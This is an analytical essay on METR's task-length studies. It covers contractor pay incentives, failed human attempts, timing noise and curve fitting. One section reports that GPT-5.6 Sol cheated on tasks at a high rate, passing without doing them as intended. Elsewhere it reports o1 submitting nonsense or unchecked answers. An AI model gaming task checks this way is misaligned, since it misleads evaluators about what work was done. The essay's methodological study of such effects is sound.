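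## Did people fail because the tasks were hard or because of the study's conditions?

METR believes that the study's conditions often caused its contractors to fail. Kwa and colleagues write that a substantial fraction of the human failures seemed to have causes that do not apply to AI models. Some contractors lacked the expertise for a task. Others gave up for unclear reasons, possibly interruptions or boredom. METR also stopped paying after eight hours on any one task, so contractors may have had little reason to finish longer ones.

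Kwa and colleagues blame much of the failure on the bonuses. They wanted as many successful attempts as possible so they could time the tasks, but they say the payment scheme gave people a reason to guess quickly or give up, then move on to tasks where they could expect to earn more. In a January list of limitations, METR (2026) repeats that people often failed for irrelevant reasons, and says this is why it left failed attempts out of its estimates of task length.

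Whether such causes make the human curve too steep, and not only too low, depends on which of them mattered most on long tasks.

### When quitting a long task is rational

*Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of METR's study, describes how the contractors who served as baseliners were paid. They earned $50 to $100 an hour. Anyone who completed a task also received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on it. The fastest person received a further bonus of their full hourly rate multiplied by the same average.

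Suppose an engineer has spent two hours on a task that people work on for six hours on average. She thinks she needs another six hours and has a 20% chance of succeeding. METR will pay her $80 an hour whether she continues or starts another task, so only the bonuses affect her choice.

- If she stays, success would bring a bonus of $40 × 6 = $240. At a 20% chance, that is worth $48. She would finish after eight hours, too late to be the fastest.
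- If she leaves, she can do six one-hour tasks in the same time. Suppose she completes 80% of such tasks and is the fastest on a quarter of them. Each task then brings an average of 0.8 × $40 + 0.25 × $80 = $52 in bonuses, or $312 for six.

Leaving earns her $264 more. She should leave even if she is certain to complete the long task, because it pays $240 and the short tasks would bring $312. Without any chance of a speed bonus, the short tasks would still bring $192, and staying would earn more only if her chance of success were above 80%. She might as well submit a guess before she leaves, since a 5% chance of being right is worth $12 and guessing takes her a minute.

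Other people's decisions can make this worse. If the average time includes people who gave up, and three colleagues each quit after an hour while she finishes in eight, the average drops to 2.75 hours. Her bonus for succeeding then falls from $240 to $110.

The example assumes that another task is waiting. If METR has nothing else for her, leaving earns her nothing, while staying earns $480 in hourly pay plus a small chance of a bonus, so she should work until her paid time runs out. Witkin argues that the average contractor had a financial reason to work slowly, because METR paid by the hour and only one person per task could win the speed bonus. He objects that this makes tasks look longer than they are, but it should also raise the success rate, since people who stay to the end of their paid time should fail less often than people who leave early.

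So the same contract could have lowered or raised human success, depending on how easily people could get more tasks. Kwa and colleagues describe contractors moving on to other work, which suggests that some was available. According to Witkin, 140 engineers made 563 attempts for HCAST, about four each, so they can't all have had an endless supply of tasks.

### Which causes would steepen the human curve?

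A cause that lowers success equally at every length makes people look worse without changing how fast they decline. To steepen the curve, a cause has to do more damage on long tasks. The table applies invented rates to three of METR's causes and shows what share of would-be successes each removes. One person in five lacks a necessary skill, whatever the length of the task. Interruptions and boredom end 5% of the remaining attempts each hour. For the cap, people's working times vary so that about one person in six needs more than twice the typical time. (Kwa and colleagues found that human times roughly follow a log-normal distribution, which has this kind of long tail.)

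| Typical time without a cap | Missing skill | Interruption or boredom | Eight-hour cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 2 hours | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 19% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 34% | 50% |

If the same share of people lacked a necessary skill at every task length, the success curve would be lower but the hazard would be unchanged. A fitted logistic curve could even be flatter, because losing a fifth of successes reduces the odds far more when success is nearly certain than when it is rare. In practice, the share probably rises with length, since longer tasks tend to need more skills.

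Interruption and boredom add a constant risk of failure per hour to the risk from the task itself. The cap has little effect on tasks of an hour or two but a severe effect on longer ones. Quitting for financial reasons, which the table leaves out, should also make success rates fall faster as tasks get longer, because the bonus for a long task is further away and less certain.

These causes can't all be as strong as they appear in the table. METR's fitted curve gives a 30% success rate at eight hours. If interruptions alone had removed a third of the successes, the success rate without them would be about 45%, which is plausible. If the cap had also halved the successes, the rate without either would be about 90%, while the corrected rate for a one-hour task would be only 60%. It is hard to believe that people would be much more reliable at eight hours than at one. METR's explanation can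 account for much of the decline only if the losses are moderate, and nobody has measured them.

### How many failures had each cause?

Kwa and colleagues don't count human failures by cause. They say only that a substantial fraction "appeared" to be of the irrelevant kind. METR recorded the contractors' screens and audio, so the researchers could have checked, but they annotated 50 of the recordings to see how people spent their time. They found that contractors spent over a quarter of it reminding themselves of things such as how to set up port forwarding, a common networking technique. This fits the claim about expertise, though needing a reminder is different from being unable to do a task.

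On the five issues from METR's own code repository, the contractors often didn't know the tools and asked things like what bootstrapping was. One issue, which required simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. The AI models of the time knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of a real codebase, and they never completed that issue in about 30 runs. These anecdotes support METR's view that people and models fail for different reasons, but they cover very few cases.

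Kwa and colleagues sorted a sample of agents' failures by cause. In 16 of 32 failed runs by o1, the agent abandoned the task early, submitting either nonsense or an answer it hadn't checked. For GPT-4, an older model, the figure was 8 of 31. Agents, like people, therefore often fail by giving up, and METR counts those runs as ordinary failures. Unlike agents, contractors may leave for better pay, but a contractor who gets stuck and submits a guess fails much as o1 often did.

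Kwa and colleagues expected a human horizon of about eight hours, so 50% of attempts at eight-hour tasks should have succeeded, but the fitted rate was 30%. That rate implies 70 failures in every 100 attempts. If better conditions would have turned some failures into successes, this must be true of 20 of the 70, or 29%, for METR's explanation to hold, which seems plausible given the incentives. If METR instead discarded failures unrelated to the tasks' difficulty, it would have to discard 40 of the 70, or 57%, to leave 30 successes in 60 attempts. Most failures on day-long tasks would then have to be of this kind.

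### Are flawed human data better than a fixed bar?

METR mostly reports 50% and 80% horizons, and plays down its human success rates. The essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that this is a mistake. A bar of 50% at every length has no known connection to what people achieve. The human curve gives about 3% at one month, so it makes little sense to require 50% of an AI before calling it human-level. (The 3% counts a month as 720 hours. A working month gives 7%.)

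The essay distinguishes long tasks that are a series of easy steps from those that are a single very hard problem, like proving a difficult theorem. It argues that the common objection that humans complete month-long jobs all the time applies only to the first kind. Nobody knows which kind METR's tasks would resemble if the suite included month-long tasks. This is a good argument against treating 50% as a human standard, but it doesn't show that the human data are accurate enough to replace that figure.

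The essay's sensitivity check shows how much an agent's rating depends on the human data. The essay rates an agent by the longest task on which it is still more reliable than METR's contractors. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, because its success rate fell almost as slowly with task length as the contractors' did. The discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* puts the same model's horizon at 35.9 minutes if well-paid people did about twice as well on the longest tasks. The projected date for AI to match people at every length moved much less, from early to late 2026. The human data may be good enough for a rough forecast, but they aren't good enough to rank a particular agent against people.

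Witkin rejects the whole exercise. Besides the pay, he objects that METR recruited mainly through its staff's professional networks, that each task has only about three successful attempts, and that many of these came from the same people. He also cites a remark by the HCAST researchers that people at work mostly attempt tasks they and their employers are confident they can do. A contractor, by contrast, may receive a task only loosely related to her specialty.

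In the comments on the essay in Transformer, one reader replied that flawed data still carry some information, and suggested that Witkin predict how a differently paid sample would perform. Witkin answered that the graph should not change anyone's views, because it is too noisy to teach us anything except that AI is improving at software engineering. That seems too strong for the human success rates. Several of the causes METR gives lower them, while hourly pay without other work raises them, as the sample of graduates from top universities probably does too. But the pay scheme alone can't easily explain a fall from 93% at a minute to 30% at eight hours. The reader's suggestion is better, since a trial with different pay would settle much of the argument.

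### What differs between the two sides

Pay is only one of the ways in which people and agents worked under different conditions.

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at each task | Usually about four people, one attempt each | Typically eight runs of the same model, now six |
| Limit | Pay stops at eight hours | A limit on tokens and time |
| AI tools | Forbidden, except on RE-Bench | The agent is itself an AI |
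| Preparation | None on similar tasks | METR adjusts the set-up on separate practice tasks |
| Attempts that break the rules | METR removes them from the successes | METR normally counts them as failures |

METR averages an agent's runs on each task, so the extra runs make its results more precise without giving it extra chances to succeed. If METR instead counted a task as solved whenever any run succeeded, an agent with a 30% chance per run would solve it 94% of the time over eight runs. METR (2026) calls eight runs per task typical. At that rate, a single model makes about 1,800 attempts across TH1.1, more than twice as many as all the people in the 2025 study combined.

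The two averages also differ in what they measure, because eight runs of one model show how often a single worker succeeds, while attempts by four people show how often members of a varied group succeed. If two of the four know the relevant tools and always succeed, while the other two always fail, the group scores 50% although none of its members has a 50% chance. An employer could give the task to someone who knows the tools, but METR's averages count all four people.

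METR treats agents and people differently when an attempt runs into these limits. Before an agent's runs, METR tries it on a small set of practice tasks and changes the set-up to remove what it calls spurious failures, which come from the software around the model. After the runs, it checks whether the model had enough tokens. If the infrastructure breaks, METR restarts the runs. Contractors who ran out of paid time or misunderstood a task had no equivalent second chance. METR may have had no affordable way to offer one, but it therefore removes some irrelevant failures from the agents' results and leaves them in people's.

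### How the treatment of cheating changes the result

METR recorded contractors partly to stop them from cheating, and screened out attempts that used forbidden AI tools. Software and human reviewers check agents' runs for any that passed without doing the task as intended, and METR's standard rule is to rescore those as failures.

The success rate can depend heavily on how a study counts cheating. Suppose 100 attempts include 40 honest successes, 40 honest failures and 20 passes obtained by cheating. The success rate is 40% if the cheats count as failures, 50% if they are discarded and 60% if they count as successes. It is unclear whether METR's totals for people still include the attempts it screened out. METR treated people and agents alike if the totals include those attempts, but used a more generous rule for people if they don't.

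For older agents the choice made little difference, but for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, it decided the result. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. R&D World, a trade publication, gives the three results:

| Treatment of Sol's cheating attempts | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours |
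| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

Discarding the attempts also removed the data for several long tasks, so the confidence interval around the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The estimates from the standard rule and the discarding rule differ by a factor of about six, which is larger than most differences between people and agents that anyone has tried to measure with these tasks.

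Counting a cheat as a failure makes sense for measuring whether the agent did the work, since a developer who fakes a test result hasn't done the job. It makes less sense for measuring ability, because an agent that cheats on a task it could have completed honestly is counted as failing, like a contractor who could have finished but left for better pay.

### When reviewers judge human work

A person's work can also fail because of how it is graded. METR (2026) studied this in March with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An automatic grader runs tests on each proposed fix, or patch. METR hired four maintainers from three of the projects to say whether they would accept 296 patches written by AI and 47 written by people. The maintainers did not know which were which.

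The projects had already accepted all 47 human patches, but the reviewers accepted only about 68% of them. With 47 patches, that figure is uncertain by plus or minus 13 percentage points or so, but it suggests that about a third of work that had already succeeded would have counted as a failure on a second review. On average, the reviewers rated these patches as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so the rejections mostly reflect disagreement about finishing touches.

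METR scored the AI patches relative to the 68% acceptance rate for human patches. If reviewers accepted 34% of a model's patches, for example, the model scored 50%. These scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the models' scores from the automatic grader. Even after allowing for their inconsistency, reviewers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some solved the problem badly or broke other code, while others did not follow the project's style.

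METR's timed tasks put people at a disadvantage, but the conditions here favoured them. Human developers had usually revised their patches after comments from colleagues, while each model had one attempt and no feedback. METR warns against reading the result as a comparison of people and AI under equal conditions. The reviewers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks and might have recognised some of the old human patches. Still, the study shows that the choice of grader can change a success rate by as much as the causes Kwa and colleagues blame for their contractors' failures.

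### Reporting standards and the cost of better data

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes standards for describing human baselines in tests of AI models' chemistry and biology abilities, which would apply equally well to software. Under these standards, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should give the human performance statistics, explain the choice of statistic if it differs from the one used for the AI, and describe the test conditions, including the resources people could use and any differences from the AI's test. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of comparison.

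Companies do not yet follow these rules consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three leading AI models from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but often inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none.

METR does better by describing its contractors' qualifications, pay and working conditions, and by explaining at length why it distrusts their success rate. It falls short on the statistics because it gives two conflicting totals for the number of attempts. A study could also meet all of these requirements without explaining why people failed, and the argument about METR's data depends on that explanation.

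An experiment could test METR's explanation directly. Researchers would give the same eight-hour tasks to two groups, one with METR's bonuses and one with a payment that rewards persistence. METR's curve predicts 30% success for the first group, and METR's expectation of an eight-hour horizon implies 50% for the second. The usual formula for the number of attempts needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 · √(2 · p̄ · (1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

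Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 0.3 and 0.5, and p̄ is their average, 0.4. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is (1.358 + 0.571)² / 0.04, or about 93 attempts per group.

At eight hours per attempt, 93 attempts take 744 hours, and the two groups together take 1,488. That is equal to 59% of all the human working time in METR's 2025 study, for one comparison at one task length. At $50 to $100 an hour, the hourly pay alone would be about $74,000 to $149,000, or somewhat less if people in the first group quit early, as METR expects.

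The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but several attempts by the same person are not. With four attempts per person and a correlation of 0.2 between them, each group needs 1.6 times as many attempts, or 149, which take 1,192 hours. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 40% versus 50%, takes about 388 independent attempts per group, or more than 3,100 hours of work.

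## How is the length of a task measured, and how does that affect the comparison?

METR's data on task length and human success come from the same few attempts, so they share many weaknesses. If METR records a six-hour task as a two-hour one, the success curves for both people and agents show their results on that task at two hours instead of six.

### How METR sets the length

When METR has usable times from people who completed a task, it takes the geometric mean of those times as the task's length. For other tasks, including those nobody attempted, a researcher estimates the length, sometimes after consulting an expert.

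The geometric mean limits the influence of one very slow person. Times of one hour and nine hours have an ordinary average of five hours but a geometric mean of three. Kwa and colleagues chose it because it predicted agents' success better. Ordinary averages would make METR's tasks about 25% longer, according to METR's January list of limitations.

The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks in TH1.0 from how long similar tasks had taken, or from test runs that did not meet the usual strict conditions. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, estimates make up 29% of all task lengths in TH1.1, but 84% (26 of 31) of those of eight hours or more.

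The other five may not have measured lengths either. TH1.1 contains exactly five RE-Bench tasks, and their eight-hour length is the time limit. If these are the five, which seems likely, then no TH1.1 task of eight hours or more has a length based on how long people took to finish it.

### What to do with failed attempts

Suppose four contractors attempt a task. One finishes in two hours, another finishes in three, and the other two give up after eight. METR's rule counts only the successful attempts, so the task gets a length of √(2 × 3) ≈ 2.4 hours, even though half of the contractors worked more than three times that long without finishing.

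Survival analysis would keep the two failures as censored attempts, each showing that the task takes that person more than eight hours. The simplest version assumes that everyone still working has the same chance of finishing in each further hour. The best estimate of this rate is the number of successes divided by the total hours worked:

completion rate = 2 / (2 + 3 + 8 + 8) ≈ 0.095 per hour

median time = ln 2 / 0.095 ≈ 7.3 hours

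The task is now three times as long. If we instead assume that working times follow a log-normal distribution, with the spread that METR finds among successful contractors, the median is about 5.7 hours. Four attempts are too few to show which assumption is right. Half of the people had finished by three hours and the other half had not finished by eight, so the typical time could be anywhere from three hours to more than eight.

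The estimate also depends on when people give up. If the two unsuccessful contractors had given up after ten minutes, the constant-rate estimate would be 1.8 hours, barely more than the 1.7 hours the same formula gives for the two successes alone. METR's payment scheme encouraged early exits, so counting the failures might increase the estimated length of many tasks much less than in the example.

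The eight-hour limit on pay shortens recorded lengths even when nobody gives up early. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives this as one reason to distrust the human times. The table shows how large the effect would be if working times were log-normal, with the same spread as before, and everyone stopped at eight hours.

| Typical time with no limit | Typical length under METR's rule |
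|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0 hours |
| 2 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 5.2 hours |

A 16-hour task would look only slightly longer than an eight-hour one, because only unusually fast people finish either in time. There is also a 44% chance that none of four people would finish the 16-hour task, and METR would then have to estimate its length.

#### How this moves the curves

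Counting the failures would increase the measured length of tasks, which would shift both the human and agent curves to the right. In the example, people's 50% success rate would be plotted at 7.3 hours instead of 2.4, and so would the agent's success rate on that task. The success rates themselves would not change, so whichever did better on the task would still be ahead.

The curves would probably also become flatter. People fail more often on long tasks, so the lengths of those tasks should grow by a larger factor. The table shows the effect on METR's human curve and on an agent with a one-hour horizon. It assumes that tasks METR records as one hour really take 1.5 hours and tasks it records as eight hours really take 24, with the factor rising smoothly in between.

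| | METR's lengths | Corrected lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's 50% horizon | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |
| Agent's slope β | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Human 50% horizon | 1.6 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Human slope β | 0.55 | 0.41 |

With the corrected task lengths, the slopes for agents and people both shrink by a quarter, so agents still decline more steeply. The curve shape κ also shrinks by a quarter, so a success curve that fits a constant hazard exactly on METR's lengths (κ = 1) would have a κ of 0.75 on the corrected ones. Whether failures follow a constant hazard therefore depends partly on how METR treats the contractors who gave up.

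#### METR's reply

Kwa and colleagues accept that leaving out failed human attempts makes tasks look shorter and agents look weaker, especially if people failed for reasons that also apply to agents, such as having to guess. METR agrees that survival analysis would increase the estimated task lengths, but defends leaving out the failures because people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

This defence does not work for attempts that end for unrelated reasons, because survival analysis can handle them. If a contractor is called away after five hours, we still know that the task takes her more than five hours. The defence is stronger for people who lacked the necessary skill. METR wants to know how long a qualified person needs, and eight hours of struggle by someone who has never used the tool tells us little about that. An analyst could keep the first kind of failure and drop the second,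 but would need to know why each person failed, and METR has not published that.

METR also argues that errors in task length hardly affect its main result, the speed at which horizons grow. Its task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that increases with length would not change the doubling time much. This is a reasonable defence of the long-run trend, but it doesn't apply to the slopes of the human and agent curves, which depend on differences between one-hour and ten-hour tasks.

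### Who METR times

Measured task lengths also depend on how well the people being timed know the work. METR says its figures "likely overestimate" how long an expert takes, because its contractors know much less about the task than someone who does similar work every day. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could complete in two hours.

The gap can be large. On issues from METR's own code repository, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The four comparisons behind that range are:

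| Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 13.8 | 64 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16.2 | 76 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 88 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | 93 minutes |

The ratios vary more than threefold, but the extra time is always between about one hour and an hour and a half. This would make sense if contractors needed a roughly fixed amount of time to learn an unfamiliar codebase. A job that takes a maintainer eight hours would then take a contractor less than ten. Four attempts on one repository are very little evidence for that, and the 113-minute attempt was not good enough to accept, so finishing the job would have taken longer.

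Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern when they checked the time estimates in SWE-bench Verified, which are for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four fixes estimated at less than 15 minutes. They took between two and three hours on each of two fixes estimated at one to four hours.

These differences affect an agent's measured time horizon. On METR's own issues, the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. If an agent had a two-hour horizon on such work, measured in contractors' time, that would equal 6 to 21 minutes of a maintainer's time by the ratios in the table. If the contractors' times instead included a fixed overhead of 80 minutes, it would equal about 40 minutes. The gap should be smaller on HCAST, since METR designed those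 tasks to need little background knowledge.

The choice of people whose times are used to measure task length can also change the measured rate of progress. Using SWE-bench Verified and its estimated completion times, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the estimates are too short for easy fixes, which would make older models look worse than they were and progress look faster. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from early 2024, had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and more than six minutes on METR's tasks. For o1, the two figures were 51 and 39 minutes.

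#### What the clock includes

In the 50 recordings that Kwa and colleagues annotated, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task might therefore contain as little as two and a half minutes of the work it is supposed to measure. Contractors also spent a quarter or more of their time looking up things they had forgotten, and this time counts towards a task's length too.

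Agents read instructions in seconds and rarely need to look up standard techniques. If two tasks each take a person three minutes of work, but one has instructions that take two minutes to read and the other nine, their measured lengths will be 5 and 12 minutes, though an agent may find them equally hard. Reading the instructions takes up a much smaller share of the time on long tasks, so this problem mostly affects short ones.

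### How noisy are the times?

In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry estimated how far the recorded task lengths are likely to be from the true ones. He measured the error in timed attempts by comparing the times of different people who completed the same task. For estimated lengths, he compared the estimates with the times of later successful attempts. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four.

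Averaging the times of several successful attempts makes the estimate more accurate. With two attempts, the geometric mean should be within a factor of two of the true length about 80% of the time, and with four it should be within a factor of about 1.7. The estimates may be less accurate than Barry's figure, because he could test them only on tasks that somebody had completed, and tasks that nobody completes are probably harder to estimate.

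Other researchers have assumed much smaller errors. *Think Fast* (2026) uses the public HCAST tasks to measure how well models work without writing out their reasoning. METR publishes no error range for the task lengths, so the paper assumes a range of 0.7 to 1.5 times each length. More careful timing may reduce the error, at least on simpler work. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) timed at least three people on each search or coding task and, like METR, dropped the times of people who got the answer wrong. Agreement between the remaining times was 0.83, where 1 would be perfect.

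#### What noise does to a curve

Random errors in length make a success curve look too flat. They put some hard tasks among the short ones and some easy tasks among the long ones, so success seems to depend less on length than it does. If tasks were spread evenly over the range and every length had the error that Barry finds in estimates, a typical agent's measured β of 0.86 would correspond to a true value of about 1.01, and people's measured 0.55 to about 0.58. The errors flatten steep curves more than gentle ones, so they may hide part of the difference between agents and people.

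When task lengths are measured with error, the longest recorded tasks are more likely to be overestimates, just as the highest exam scores are more likely to include some luck. An agent that completes an overestimated task gets credit for longer work than it did. Dropping failed attempts causes an error in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which error is larger for METR's longest tasks. Tom Cunningham, who also works at METR, has pointed out that a systematic error in those lengths could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

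Barry tried two corrections. The simpler one was to cut every length above eight hours down to eight, which reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. The other, called SIMEX, adds still more noise to the lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates backwards to a version with no noise. He fitted the formula:

H(λ) = H(0) · e^(bλ)

Here H(0) is the horizon on METR's actual data, λ is the amount of added noise relative to the noise already there, and b measures how fast the horizon grows with noise. Setting λ to −1 removes the existing noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, this reduced the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes and slightly raised the 80% horizon. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, noise had little effect on the 50% horizon.

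The extrapolation is very uncertain. When Barry doubled the noise, Opus 4.6's horizon sometimes did not change and sometimes rose by 150%. He can't rule out a true reduction anywhere between zero and 60% for the best models. In January, METR had reported that adding random noise to human times barely changed its results. The two findings are compatible because METR's was about a trend over six years, while Barry's is about single models near the edge of the task suite.

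#### Other choices that matter as much

Barry found that failures on very easy tasks can change the estimate of a horizon that is hours long. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there flatten the curve and push its 50% point further out. When he changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed on a task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

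Fitting other reasonable curves to the same model changed its 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by about two. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on task families that Barry left out of the fit. This suggests that METR has too little data to show reliably how the slope differs between models.

The choice of tasks had a similar effect. About 15% of TH1.1 is public, and removing those tasks cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to just over seven hours, mostly because the model did very well on RE-Bench. Barry thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of his modelling choices. None of his models included people's failed attempts, so the effect of leaving them out is still unmeasured.

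### Are longer tasks harder for AI?

Even perfectly measured lengths are useful only if longer tasks are harder for agents, and on average they are. Kwa and colleagues report that the logarithm of the time humans take accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' average success. But agents do worse than length predicts on tasks that Kwa and colleagues call "messy", such as those with unclear feedback or a limited resource. They scored each task by how many of 16 such features it had, and found that success fell by about eight percentage points with each additional feature. METR's longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

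Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time comes from estimating difficulty separately from length:

log-odds that AI j completes task i = α(j) − β · θ(i)

Here α is an AI's ability and θ is a task's difficulty. A task that only the strongest AIs complete gets a high θ. The curve with the flat stretch is a smooth fit linking θ to human time, and it allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

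An AI with a 15-minute horizon is therefore only slightly better than one with a four-minute horizon at any task length, although METR's plot shows an almost fourfold difference. On METR's fitted curve for people, success falls from 89% on 2-minute tasks to 66% on 30-minute tasks. If that curve is right over this range, people's success rate drops noticeably while AIs' stays about the same, the opposite of the overall pattern. However, METR fitted a smooth logistic curve to people's results, which would hide any flat stretch in their data too.

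The time contractors spend on instructions could explain part of the flat region, but that region extends to tasks well beyond 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian take METR's human times as accurate, so they can't distinguish errors in those times from a real plateau in difficulty. Random error of the same size at every task length would flatten the whole curve, so it wouldn't by itself explain why only this part is flat.

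They also found that their ability scores, rescaled to fit METR's, match METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own improved horizons do. METR's numbers may therefore work better as general ability scores than as numbers of hours. There is also no reason to expect the link between time and difficulty to stay the same beyond 30 hours, the length of METR's longest tasks.

#### Other kinds of work

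The link between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for agents is looser outside software. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary computer programs, sorts tasks by how long a skilled person needs. Of the tasks that take people more than two hours, 76% are hard for agents, but so are 44% of those that take less than half an hour, often because agents have trouble seeing and using the screen. METR reports that horizons for visual computer work are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. METR would have expected one, since price should roughly reflect the hours involved, and has no explanation for its absence.

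*BRIDGE* (2026) describes a way to estimate how long tasks take people without timing them on every new benchmark. The method estimates each task's difficulty from which models succeed, then converts that difficulty into human time using tasks that people have already completed. This is much cheaper, but it would be a poor way to compare people with agents. If agents find a task hard, the method will assign it a long human time, even if people could finish it quickly. Agents' success would then fall with length partly because of how the lengths were calculated.

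#### What a loose link does to the human and agent curves

METR's curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. A task that is much harder than its length suggests affects the fit in the same way as a task whose length was measured wrongly, so differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length also flatten the curve. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) instead models each task's difficulty as depending partly on its human time and partly on chance. An agent's success rate could fall steeply as tasks get harder for that agent, but only gradually as their human time increases.

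In METR's fits, success declines more steeply with task length for agents than for people. This difference is probably not a result of measuring tasks in human hours. Human time should predict people's failures at least as well as agents' failures, since a task that takes people longer gives them more opportunities to get stuck or run out of paid time. If human time predicts agents' failures less well, that should make their curve flatter than the human curve. The exception would be if differences in skill between METR's contractors flatten the human curve even more than this weaker link flattens the agents' curve.

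## Do people and agents fail at a constant rate as tasks get longer?

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, gave the simplest answer for agents in May 2025: yes, roughly. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, treats a long task as a chain of subtasks, all of which must succeed. A task that takes a person an hour might consist of 60 one-minute steps. If an agent completes each step with probability q, independently of the others, it completes the hour-long task with probability q^60, and a task of t minutes with probability q^t. This is the exponential curve, and its half-life is:

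h = ln 2 / (−ln q)

METR originally estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes. If the failure rate is constant, this corresponds to a success rate (q) of about 98.8% per minute of human work, or about one fatal mistake in every 85 minutes of such work.

If the failure rate is constant, dividing a task into smaller steps doesn't change the chance of completing it. An agent with a 60-minute half-life has an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute step and a 50% chance of completing six in a row. Likewise, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

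Ord suggests that a good fit to this model would mean agents are not very good at recovering from their mistakes, but an agent could repair many of its mistakes and still fit the model. If an agent repairs half of its mistakes, however far into the task it is, its hazard is half as large but still constant, so its half-life doubles and the curve keeps the same shape. Recovery gives the curve a gentler shape only if agents repair a larger share of their mistakes on longer tasks.

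### Testing the half-life on agents

If the failure rate is constant, the ratio between any two horizons is fixed, and the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that predicts an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, or 0.25 times the 50% horizon, which Ord considers within the margin of error.

He is right that the data can't rule out a half-life for this one agent. On 15-minute tasks, a constant hazard predicts 84% success and METR's curve gives 80%. Telling the two apart reliably would take about 750 independent attempts at tasks of that length, and METR had 97 HCAST tasks ranging from a minute to 30 hours. The 50% horizon is also uncertain. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and on none lasting two to four hours. METR's 59 minutes comes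 from fitting a smooth curve through that sudden drop.

Ord also drew exponential curves over METR's curves for six agents. Judged by eye, the exponentials fit better for some agents, worse for others and about equally well overall. He preferred the exponential because it has one parameter and METR's curve has two, but he called for a formal comparison.

Most other agents fit the prediction less well than Sonnet does. A commenter in the discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* lists how many times longer the 50% horizon is than the 80% horizon for 15 models. A constant hazard predicts 3.1, and every model on the list is above that. On a Weibull curve, the ratio equals 3.1^(1/κ), so each ratio corresponds to a value of κ:

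| Agent | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | κ that gives this ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 3.5 | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Ord's figure) | 4 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 | 5.2 | 0.69 |
| Grok 4 | 7.1 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 8.5 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.6 | 0.48 |

METR's fitting procedure caused part of this pattern, because until March 2026 it unintentionally penalised steep slopes. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, METR, 2026) explains that this made every curve slightly too shallow. The error lowered 80% horizons in general and raised the 50% horizons of strong models, and both changes increase the ratio. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by at most 20%, so it is unlikely to bring a ratio of 5 or more down to 3.1.

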